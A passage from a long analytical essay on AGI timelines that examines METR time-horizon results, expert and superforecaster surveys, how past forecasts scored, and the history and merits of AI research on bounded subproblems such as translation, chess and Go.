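METR's own results also support this. Kwa and colleagues found that models performed much worse on "messier" tasks, which have less structure. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that no model at that time succeeded at more than 30% of the messiest half. METR also found that scores fall substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests. The November update added tasks that need judgement, and models failed at designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results.

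Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended work. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they object to predicting the future of all work from the part that computers can grade. They also think people and institutions will determine the pace of AI's effects more than capability will. In an earlier paper that MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes, Kapoor and other colleagues warned that benchmarks can understate what AI does in real use as well as overstate it. For example, an automatic test might fail a system over a formatting mistake that any colleague would fix.

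How much the gap delays AGI depends on whether open-ended ability is only behind or also growing more slowly. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in other fields, from very different starting levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Suppose the horizon for some kind of open-ended work is a hundredth of coding's 27 hours, or about 16 minutes. If it also doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach a work year in a little under four years, two years after coding does. If it doubles half as fast, it would take nearly eight years.

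Nobody has measured that second rate well. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving at hard-to-score tasks, which gives the optimists some support, but METR needs human judges for many of these tasks and has only begun to collect results. Naam found a 33- to 41-fold gap between projected task lengths and everyday use, which gives another rough idea of the distance. That gap is a little over five doublings, or about a year and a half at the current pace. A delay of that length would move a 2027 forecast to 2028 or 2029, well short of 2050.

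The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher depends most on research taste, which is much closer to open-ended work. A company could partly make up for poor taste by having AI run far more experiments, but each one uses computing power, and somebody has to decide which results to pursue. Designing a useful evaluation, which the models couldn't do for METR, is a small part of this sort of work. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to do the whole job better than the best human team within about a year.

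## Asking experts and forecasters for dates

People who forecast dates can consider factors that trend lines leave out because nobody has measured them, such as missing ideas, politics and work that computers can't grade, though they may judge these poorly. The largest attempts to collect such forecasts are the Expert Surveys on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts has run since 2016. These surveys produced the 2047 median for HLMI.

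### How a survey arrives at 2047

In October 2023, AI Impacts emailed people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 and offered them $50 to take part in a survey. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 18,459 of the addresses worked and 2,778 people, or 15%, answered at least one question.

Each person who got the survey's HLMI question gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points to estimate that person's probability for every year. They then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The average reaches 50% in 2047.

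They had good reason to average the probabilities rather than the years. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the answers and found that the mean time until a 10% chance of FAOL was about 508,000 years, while the median was 40. The mean was so high because a few people had typed enormous numbers, which get nearly all the weight in an average of years.

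Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's answers. Gamma curves have only two adjustable parameters, so they usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski refitted everyone's answers with curves that pass through all three points, and the combined result hardly changed.

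How the experts' answers are combined makes more difference. Suppose one expert is certain that HLMI will arrive in 2030, a second is certain of 2050 and a third of 2100. The mean of their probabilities is 33% by 2040 and 67% by 2060. The median is 0% by 2040 and 100% by 2060, because it depends only on the middle expert and ignores how far away the others are. The same effect appears in the survey data, where a median curve looks much more confident than a mean curve. Adamczewski chose the median, mainly for convenience, and had "very low" confidence that it was an improvement. The mean seems more sensible for a reader who has no idea which expert to trust, since it gives the chance that HLMI arrives by a given date if one expert, picked at random, is right.

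Adamczewski also pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, on the grounds that both describe roughly the same event.

| Answers used | Combined by | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| HLMI and FAOL | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The same survey can therefore give a midpoint of 2047 or 2073. Pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers accounts for nearly all of that difference, and using the median makes the range narrower. Adamczewski argues for pooling because people otherwise quote whichever date they like. Of seven academic articles that cited either result, six gave only HLMI and none gave only FAOL. But 2073 is a compromise between two inconsistent sets of answers, and weighting them differently would change the date.

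A single date can't show how much the respondents disagreed. When they were asked, in effect, how likely full automation was by 2048, a quarter of them gave it less than a 1% chance and another quarter gave it more than 60%. The narrow band around the average curve in the published survey's chart shows how precisely the survey measured the average, though it is easy to mistake for the range of opinion. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

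### Asking for years or for probabilities

The organisers randomly split respondents into two groups. One group saw three probabilities and supplied the years, while the other saw three years and supplied the probabilities. Somebody with a settled view should describe the same curve either way. These are the median raw answers for HLMI, as Adamczewski reports them:

| Probability shown | Median answer | Years shown | Median answer |
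|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years | 10% |
| 50% | 20 years | 20 years | 30% |
| 90% | 50 years | 40 years | 50% |

The first group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. The second gave it only a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. After fitting curves, Grace and colleagues put the 50% point 17 years away (2040) for the first group and 34 years away (2057) for the second. The published date of 2047 lies between those dates because the survey used both versions. Using only one would have moved the date seven years earlier or ten years later, even with the same population and definition.

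Nobody knows which version of the question better reflects what researchers believe. People given a list of years can answer 0%, and some did, while people given a probability, such as 10%, have to name a year and may name a fairly close one. But the listed years may suggest a reasonable range, leading respondents to spread their probability across it and save some for later years. Many respondents may also have had no settled view until the survey asked for one.

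Framing matters less when comparing one survey with the next, because the surveys used the same mix of questions. The median date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, but it fell to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after roughly 15 months that included the launch of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey invited authors from six venues instead of two, but those from the new venues gave similar answers. Even the more cautious framing in 2023 produced a shorter wait than the combined figure from 2022, which was 37 years. So researchers did change their minds, although the surveys don't measure their earlier and later views very precisely.

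AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers for the next survey, ESPAI 2024, in December 2024 and posted it in 2026. Its most striking forecast, about mathematics, is already out of date.

### LEAP and Metaculus in 2026

ESPAI recruits respondents again for each survey, while LEAP surveys the same panel every month. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes the LEAP panel as more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters. The superforecasters either finished in the top 2% of a US government-funded forecasting tournament or earned a certificate from the company Good Judgment.

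In the wave of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median superforecaster and the median expert both gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does arrive, the median year was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. Without that assumption, the superforecasters' answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047.

The same wave repeated a question from nine months earlier about AI's impact by 2040. Panelists used the statistician Nate Silver's ten-point scale for ranking technologies, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average expectation rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups narrowed from 0.36 to 0.17 points.

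Anyone can forecast on Metaculus. Its main AGI question is *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* In early December 2026, the median forecast among about 1,900 forecasters was April 2030. Barnett (2020) wrote the question, so there is a long record of how the answer has moved.

| Date of forecast | Median | Middle half of the probability |
|---|---|---|
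| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | – |
| Between July and October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Early December 2026 | April 2030 | – |

The date is back where it was 22 months earlier, but that doesn't mean nothing changed. In February 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by October 2026. It didn't, at least not by the question's rules. If they had learned nothing else, they should have dropped that 25% and rescaled the rest, which would have moved the median to about 2034. They have moved it four years earlier than that, presumably because of what AI did in the meantime. (The crowd has also grown by several hundred people, so some of the change may come from who is answering.)

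Individual forecasters' dates moved back and forth in much the same way. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) collected repeated forecasts from named people. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025, several moved them later during 2025, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again. The post's author admits to having a fair idea of the next revision's direction, which a coherent forecaster shouldn't have. Forecasters may be reacting too strongly to the last few model releases, but news of a real slowdown followed by a real speed-up would produce a similar pattern.

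### Scoring the forecasts that have resolved

Nobody can score the AGI dates yet, but the same groups have also made many shorter forecasts. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters and asked them 172 questions, 38 of which have now resolved. Four of those were about AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

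| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups were surprised, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts had given each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters had. The four outcomes weren't independent, because rapid progress in language models contributed to all of them. Counted as one surprise, they favour the experts by roughly 3 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if they had been independent.

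The superforecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. Like the other group, they expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and direct air capture to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide as it did. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule of extending the current trend or assuming no change. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, where things often stay as they are, and the habits that helped them there may have hurt their forecasts about AI.

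The ESPAI 2024 forecast was further off. Todd reports that the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came less than two years after the survey. If the chance of success was the same every year, that median still implied about a 4% chance of success by September 2026. The miss is hard to blame on bad luck alone, because AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

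LEAP's experts were less wrong when they answered in 2025. Karger and colleagues report a median 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. That is easier than solving one unaided, and the panel had seen more of 2025. Todd, who sits on the panel, had given only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

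Todd's October 2026 comparison covers many more forecasts, including Todd's own. It finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These findings warrant some caution because Todd chose which forecasts to compare and had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. A finding that forecasters were too cautious supports that argument. But Todd also reports personal misses and, of five formal forecasts, scores three as within the stated range and two as much too slow.

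Most of the figures hold up. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers, Todd predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of LEAP predicted. AI had already reached 40% at the end of 2025 and was at 94% by September 2026. Todd's claim about time horizons, that most forecasters expected an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI reached this in April, is a little too strong. The result METR published on May 8 was 3 hours 6 minutes, just short of the LEAP experts' median of 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' 3.5. But more than seven months of 2026 remained. If 80% horizons are still about a fifth of 50% horizons, November's 50% horizon of 27 hours implies an 80% horizon of more than five hours, which is above both medians.

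On the same assumption, AI would reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% success in early 2027. In the spring, the median forecast for that milestone was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

A different group did much better at forecasting benchmark results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025 by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. The table compares their median forecasts with some of those that Todd collected.

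| Quantity | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | AI Digest | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-Bench Verified score (coding), end of 2025 | AI Digest | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Cybench score (hacking), end of 2025 | AI Digest | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
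| Americans who call technology the top national problem, end of 2025 | AI Digest | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% | Too low |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | Too low |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | Most forecasters | No | No | Right |

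The AI Digest group's FrontierMath forecast for 2025 was almost exactly right. Months later, most LEAP participants expected AI to score lower than that in 2026. Some people therefore did foresee the progress on benchmarks, and many of them had joined the AI Digest survey because they follow AI closely.

Revenue exceeded even their forecasts, partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. But even if they had started from the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, and tripled it, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

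Earlier forecasts were less one-sided. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 32 milestones in the 2016 researcher survey seven years later and judged the predictions "just right" overall, with errors in both directions. Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power, counts of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Forecasters seem to misjudge AI's test scores more than they underestimate AI in general.

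Todd says one cause is a failure to think in ratios. A test score that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled, and if the underlying progress is exponential, the step from 10% to 20% should take about as long. A forecaster who sees a rise of two points and predicts another two will greatly underestimate progress. Todd also kept predicting a pace between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but the faster one continued.

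### Company leaders and other interested parties

Heads of AI companies give the earliest dates. According to Wladawsky-Berger, they predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in early 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Elon Musk had said that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025.

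Musk's deadline has passed, and Amodei's runs until the end of 2027. By September, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, had graded five prominent AI predictions and marked four as missed. Three of the four came from company leaders: Musk's, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, and one by OpenAI's Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample. The results are also consistent with Todd's view that things company leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. The ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, though it may have been more accurate than a superforecaster's.

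Todd's rule is hard to extend to AGI because the six-month cases fit two versions of it equally well. Amodei's outer date was about three years away when he gave it. If leaders' predictions come true up to a year late, the rule gives the end of 2028. If they take up to three times as long as predicted, it gives the end of 2033 or early 2034.

A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* objects to citing these people at all, because company heads have to impress investors and so have every reason to state the shortest timelines they can. The commenter compares this to relying on tobacco executives to tell us whether tobacco is safe. That is a good reason to discount their dates, but not to ignore them. Company heads see their own unreleased models and know how much computing power is on order, and over the past 18 months their forecasts were less wrong than most. An outsider can't tell how much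 of an early date comes from private knowledge rather than salesmanship.

The other groups have their own biases, mostly from who takes part. In the 2023 survey, researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, though most groups responded at similar rates. Grace and colleagues also note that publishing good papers about AI doesn't make their respondents good at forecasting it. The AI Digest recruited through its newsletter and social media. Half its respondents expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. People who think AGI is distant have little reason to forecast next year's benchmark scores for the AI Digest or to join the Metaculus crowd. Their absence would make both groups' dates earlier.

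### From missed benchmarks to a missed date

Even if LEAP's experts were far too low in their FrontierMath forecast, we can't conclude that 2050 is too late for AGI unless the same mistake went into both forecasts.

Suppose an expert in the spring of 2026 put AGI 24 years away and then learned that AI was improving on benchmarks twice as fast as expected. How far the date should move depends on how much of the 24 years the expert had set aside for abilities that benchmarks measure. The rest might be for judgement, learning on the job or an idea that nobody has had yet. If those parts come one after the other, halving the first gives:

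| Share of the wait set aside for what benchmarks measure | New wait | New date |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12 years | 2038 |
| Half | 18 years | 2044 |
| A quarter | 21 years | 2047 |
| None | 24 years | 2050 |

An expert may reasonably keep a forecast of 2050 despite high benchmark scores. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued for a wait of several decades. He disagrees with Eli Lifland mainly about how much benchmarks reveal about progress toward AGI, and less about how fast the scores will rise. High scores can't refute someone who expected them. But an expert who predicted low scores and gave them as a reason for a late date can't keep using that reason if the scores turn out high.

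The AI Digest survey allows a rough test. People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted faster benchmark progress than the others, so the two kinds of forecast are connected. But they were no more accurate, and people with later dates scored very slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. The 2022 tournament also found no clear relationship between accuracy on short-range questions and estimates of long-range risks, though those risks were catastrophes, not the arrival of AGI. Neither result is strong. The AI Digest test covers only 2025, when the median forecast was close on most benchmarks, so neither group had much room to do better. In 2026, benchmark scores have been well above many forecasts, which should separate the two groups more clearly.

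For people who doubt benchmarks, revenue is better evidence than test scores, because customers don't pay for test scores. Nearly everyone underestimated revenue, including people who expected AGI within five years. Anyone who chose a late date because they expected AI to stay impressive but not very useful should therefore move it earlier. The correct forecasts that AI would not yet have a large effect on jobs and GDP don't help either side much, because both sides made them. Todd did so while arguing that AGI by 2030 was quite possible.

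The mathematics forecasts may be the most informative, depending on why people got them wrong. Todd had thought there might be a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having a new insight. If many of the researchers who said 2054 thought the same, their mistake matters well beyond mathematics, and they should move their AGI dates earlier by more than a few lucky benchmark results would justify. But a computer can check a proof in a way it can't check a business strategy. An expert who thinks AI progress depends mainly on whether the work can be checked this way can accept the mathematics result and still expect a long wait for AGI.

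LEAP's spring forecasts came before the Navier–Stokes proof and METR's November findings, so they don't show how the experts weighed either. The panel had already seen AI beat many of its forecasts, but its experts raised their expectation of AI's impact by only a fifth of a point. They may have thought benchmarks mattered little, or been slow to react. Asking each panelist to explain their date would help distinguish these two possibilities.

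Forecasting may soon rely less on people. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, at far lower cost than a team of superforecasters. Nobody yet knows how quickly their accuracy falls on less ordinary questions, such as when AGI will arrive.

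## The case for working on subproblems

Researchers can choose to work on chess or translation without knowing whether progress there brings AGI closer. Each is a subproblem, a bounded task that someone can work on for its own use or as part of a larger goal. Defenders of working on subproblems say that anyone can check whether a program beats the champion, while there is no way to check whether a research programme is halfway to AGI. They add that a solution is useful even if AGI never arrives, and that people are bad at guessing which parts of a problem are hard until they try to solve it.

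Let *q* be the chance that a project solves its subproblem, *u* the value of the solution in use, *G* the value of reaching AGI, and *d* the amount by which the solution raises the chance of getting there. The project is then worth

*q*(*u* + *dG*)

plus whatever people learn if it fails. The comparison with climbing a tree to reach the moon is an attack on *d*. Even if *d* is zero, the project is still worth *qu*.

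That is enough for somebody who wants a translation program, but not for somebody who wants AGI and values it as much as 10,000 good translation programs. For that person, a solution that raises the chance of AGI by 0.01 percentage points is worth twice as much as one that doesn't raise it, and a solution that raises it by 1 percentage point is worth about 100 times as much. People who care mainly about AGI will therefore choose between subproblems almost entirely on *d*, which nobody knows how to measure.

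### Turing, Papert and Dreyfus

Turing ended the 1950 paper on the imitation game by asking where machines should start. Many people favoured chess. Another possibility was to give a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English as people teach a child, by pointing at things and naming them. Turing didn't know which was right and thought researchers should try both. He concluded that we can see only a short way ahead, but that we can see "plenty there that needs to be done".

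Turing had already suggested dividing the larger problem into two parts: writing a much simpler program that could learn like a child, and then educating it. He expected the imitation game to require a program of about a billion binary digits, and he could write about a thousand a day. At that rate, sixty people would need fifty years to write it, provided they threw nothing away. With a child program, experimenters could teach it, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing had tried teaching one himself with rewards and punishments, but didn't consider the experiment a real success.

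Chess and English are tasks, while learning is an ability that many tasks require. The AI pioneer Allen Newell drew a similar distinction in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*. In his account, AI mostly advances by taking on one task after another, crudely at first and then better, but a historian could also follow its work on functions such as recognition and problem-solving methods. Researchers can divide the problem of intelligence either way, and their choice affects how useful a solution is to others.

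Papert used aviation to explain why work on subproblems looks unimpressive to outsiders. At the start of the twentieth century, inventors built whole aeroplanes and flew them. By 1968, the people working on supersonic airliners included metallurgists and mathematicians who could not build or fly an aeroplane. An observer who judged each of them by whether they had personally got an aeroplane to fly would think the field had stalled.

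Papert thought Dreyfus had made this mistake when he complained that a robot at MIT took minutes to pick up a block. The experimenters had deliberately chosen a slow electronic eye because it made their programs easier to write and change. They were studying methods of machine vision, and could learn almost nothing about those from the robot's speed. Papert compared Greenblatt's chess program with the Wright brothers' first aircraft. The aircraft's twelve seconds in the air mattered less than the decision to make it unstable enough for a pilot to control. Greenblatt's equivalent decision was to design a program that programmers could easily understand and modify.

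The comparison shows how a field can progress without producing a complete machine, but not that AI was progressing this way. The metallurgists knew that aeroplanes flew, whereas nobody had built a generally intelligent machine for the AI specialists to improve. Specialists can also make progress on the parts of something that never gets built, as with Papert's other example, the atomic aircraft, which the United States had already given up on in 1961.

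Dreyfus conceded more than his reputation suggests, writing that people who feel that "some concrete results are better than none" can't be refuted. He did so grudgingly, adding that alchemists could always justify their work in the same way. But his own short-term advice was also to work on subproblems. He suggested that a chess player could pick out a promising area of the board and let a machine count out the variations, and that a translator could use a mechanical dictionary. He also thought the failures were useful as evidence against the theory that all thinking consists of discrete, determinate steps. He disagreed with AI researchers much more about *d* than about *u*.

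### Machine translation

Anthony Oettinger of Harvard produced the first mechanical dictionary in 1954. A decade later he thought the outlook for fully automatic, high-quality translation was "grim", and his laboratory had dropped Russian to work on English syntax. In 1966 a US government advisory committee chaired by John Pierce, an early sceptic about AI, reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translation. American funding for machine translation then fell sharply.

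Researchers could build useful systems by narrowing the problem. For about two decades from the late 1970s, a program called Météo translated Canadian weather forecasts from English into French. Forecasts use few words and repeat the same kinds of sentence, so handwritten rules could cover most of them. Météo was a practical success, but it didn't bring anyone closer to building a general translator.

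The general translators came from methods that learned from examples. Around 1990, researchers at IBM used the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament to estimate which words and phrases corresponded. In 2014, researchers working on neural translation developed "attention", which lets a network give more weight to the words in the original sentence that matter most for the next word it produces. Three years later, a team at Google designed the transformer, a network that relies almost entirely on attention, and tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French. Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers.

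Translation contributed one of the main ideas behind general AI systems, some sixty years after the first machine-translation dictionaries. It was a good place to find such an idea because the problem was bounded. Networks could learn from millions of sentences that people had already translated, and researchers could compare new and old methods on the same text.

The early researchers learned where the difficulty lay, even though their dictionaries failed and were not an early version of the transformer. In 1963 Oettinger named choosing the right word from its context as the major unsolved problem, and attention handles context well. Later researchers hardly needed him to tell them that context matters, though. We also can't tell whether somebody would have invented the transformer anyway while working on another problem, such as speech recognition.

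### Chess and Go

Deep Blue's victory produced little of direct use outside chess, and it didn't reveal the general principles of intelligence that early researchers had hoped to find in the game. Within chess, programs became excellent opponents and analysts, and professionals now prepare with them. This is close to the partnership Dreyfus proposed, except that the machine is now much stronger than the human.

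Go contributed more because DeepMind solved it with a learning method that could be reused on other problems. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. In 2017 a successor that started with only the rules and learned by playing itself won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee. DeepMind then used the same method in AlphaZero to train strong players of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Each trained player could still play only one game. But in 2024 DeepMind combined the method with a language model to prove theorems, and solved several International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

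| Work | What it returned in use | What it contributed to general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical dictionaries, 1950s | A limited aid for translators | A clearer idea of what was hard |
| Météo, from the 1970s | Two decades of translated forecasts | Almost nothing |
| Neural translation, 2014–2017 | Cheap, fluent translation | The transformer |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Strong opponents and analysis for chess players | Evidence of how far search and computing power could go |
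| AlphaGo and AlphaZero, 2016–2017 | New strategies for players | A learning method that also worked in mathematics |

Translation and chess both appear in the table with very low and very high contributions to general ability, chess because AlphaZero plays it too. The choice of problem mattered less than whether the solution worked on other problems. Two problems are a small sample, but they suggest that researchers can test a method early by trying it on a second task that its designers didn't have in mind. A mechanical dictionary would have failed this test immediately. AlphaZero's method worked across board games, and transformers later worked for images and protein structures as well as text.

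### Nilsson's objection

A field can solve one subproblem after another and drift away from the goal that made those subproblems interesting. Nilsson (1995) wrote in *Eye on the Prize* that AI had done this. Its original aim was a program with a person's general problem-solving ability, but researchers had moved to "performance programs", each highly competent in one narrow area.

The drift can happen without anyone giving up on general intelligence. Suppose a general program scores 60% on each of ten tasks, while ten specialised programs each score 90% on a different task. Ten funders who each care about a different task will all choose the specialised program, and nobody will pay for the general one, even if it has much more room to improve. Funders also want regular results, which specialised programs are much better at supplying. Hayes-Roth (1997), in *Artificial Intelligence*, thought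 a field ought to be able to show incremental progress, though not every week, and believed that many AI funders agreed.

Nilsson answered that the specialised work wouldn't be wasted. He expected researchers to return to general programs, which would use the specialised ones as tools, as people do. This was a good prediction. AI agents now write and run code, search databases and operate ordinary software.

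Many of the partial results were also useful long before there were general programs to use them. Nilsson's (2010) history of AI describes several that ended up in everyday products. One is A\*, a method for finding a route through a network, which Nilsson and two colleagues developed while working on the robot Shakey. It first explores the routes with the lowest sum of distance travelled so far and estimated distance remaining. Computer games now use A\* to move their characters, and route-finding programs use similar techniques.

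In medicine, a 1970s program called MYCIN, which advised on infections, led to one that helped manage cancer treatment. That program led to ATHENA, which advises doctors on high blood pressure and was in use at several American veterans' hospitals when Nilsson wrote. Medical programs could be useful even if they made mistakes. In one evaluation of a program that reads electrocardiograms, two cardiologists corrected 7.8% of its heart-rhythm readings for 3,954 patients without pacemakers.

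These uses show that the work wasn't wasted, but it may still have delayed general AI. Nilsson thought the return to general programs was beginning in 1995, and widely capable language models took about another 25 years. On Moravec's figures, though, a typical AI program had almost no more computing power in 1990 than in 1960, so a field devoted to general intelligence might have failed throughout those decades for lack of hardware. Much of the hardware eventually came from a specialised product, the graphics chips that companies had developed for video games, which turned out to be good at training neural networks. Work on specialised programs probably did delay general AI, but by less than the history of those programs suggests.

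### Sutton's objection

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, complains instead in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers work as though the computing power available to them were fixed. If it were, building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But far more computing power becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical project. Sutton argues the main lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that exploit more computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin.

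Suppose expert knowledge makes a program as good as a simpler one with ten times the computing power. If the power available for a given price doubles every two years, the simpler program will reach the expert program's current level in about 6.6 years (2 × log₂(10)). The expert program will stay ahead if it benefits as much from faster machines. Sutton thinks it usually won't benefit as much, because the built-in knowledge makes it more complicated and less able to use the extra power.

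Chess is one of Sutton's main examples. Many computer chess researchers had tried to build in human understanding of the game, and he recalls their dismay when a program using massive, deep search beat Kasparov. He finds the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concludes that the contents of minds are too complicated to build in by hand, so researchers should build in only methods that can discover this complexity. Turing's plan to write a child program and educate it was an early version of this approach.

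This is a strong objection to handwritten solutions, but not to bounded problems, since all of Sutton's examples are bounded problems. Researchers could see that search had beaten handwritten knowledge in chess because chess has a winner. If they had been trying to build "intelligence", with no agreed test, supporters of handwritten knowledge could have kept claiming to be ahead.

The history is also less one-sided than the lesson suggests. A grandmaster helped IBM's engineers tune how Deep Blue judged positions, so it combined search with much human knowledge. People had to design the transformer, which uses computing power very well, and better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for a given result by about as much as cheaper chips have reduced its price. A solution may also be worth having even if a better one eventually replaces it. Météo's rules would compare poorly with a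 modern language model, but they gave Canadians twenty years of translated forecasts. People who want to build AGI should take Sutton's advice seriously, but it can reasonably be ignored when the goal is a useful product in the next few years.

### Fire and the wheel

Dreyfus thought his tree climber should come down and perhaps discover fire and the wheel, not start work on a moon rocket. So he too favored working on subproblems, but ones that lead toward the final goal. Work on other subproblems takes effort away from these, and researchers who are pleased with each small advance may never notice that they are working on the wrong ones.

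Dreyfus was right that the choice of subproblem matters, but it's very hard to make in advance. People wanted fire and the wheel for warmth, cooking and moving heavy things, and their part in space travel became clear only thousands of years later. If people had ranked projects by how much closer each one brought them to the moon, climbing a tree would have come first. Dreyfus's example therefore supports solving useful problems more than trying to pick out the ones that lead to a distant goal.

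His own choice illustrates the difficulty. He recommended that researchers look in the long run to machines that weren't digital computers. If the field had followed his advice, it would have abandoned the kind of machine that today's language models run on. Turing's advice to try both chess and English looks better in hindsight, because work on language contributed far more than Deep Blue's kind of chess, and in 1950 many people would have expected the opposite.

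Researchers can still get some evidence about which methods to pursue by trying each one on a second task. This test would have exposed the weakness of the early dictionaries long before 1966. It is less good at identifying fundamental advances, because a promising method can fail at everything until it has enough computing power. Neural networks were in that position for decades, which is a reason to keep some people working on methods that currently look worse.

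### Should AGI be the goal at all?

The most thorough recent case for many specific goals comes from Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- People use the same word and wrongly assume that they share a goal.
- Vague concepts lead to experiments that can't refute anything.
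- Researchers present choices about values as purely technical.
- Luck and incentives, rather than merit, decide which goals the field adopts.
- Developers rely on a system's generality to put off deciding what it is for.
- The people whom AI affects, and experts from other disciplines, have little say.

They recommend stating goals very specifically, pursuing many goals by many methods, and involving more people in choosing them. They also suggest dividing computing power more evenly instead of devoting most of it to AGI. They support this with the history of neural networks, which the field neglected for decades while industry invested in expert systems.

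They also consider the reply that researchers could keep AGI as the goal and define it better, and admit they can't rule this out. But people usually want AGI as a goal because it promises one large, unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also think the words "intelligence" and "general" will keep attracting hype however carefully researchers define them.

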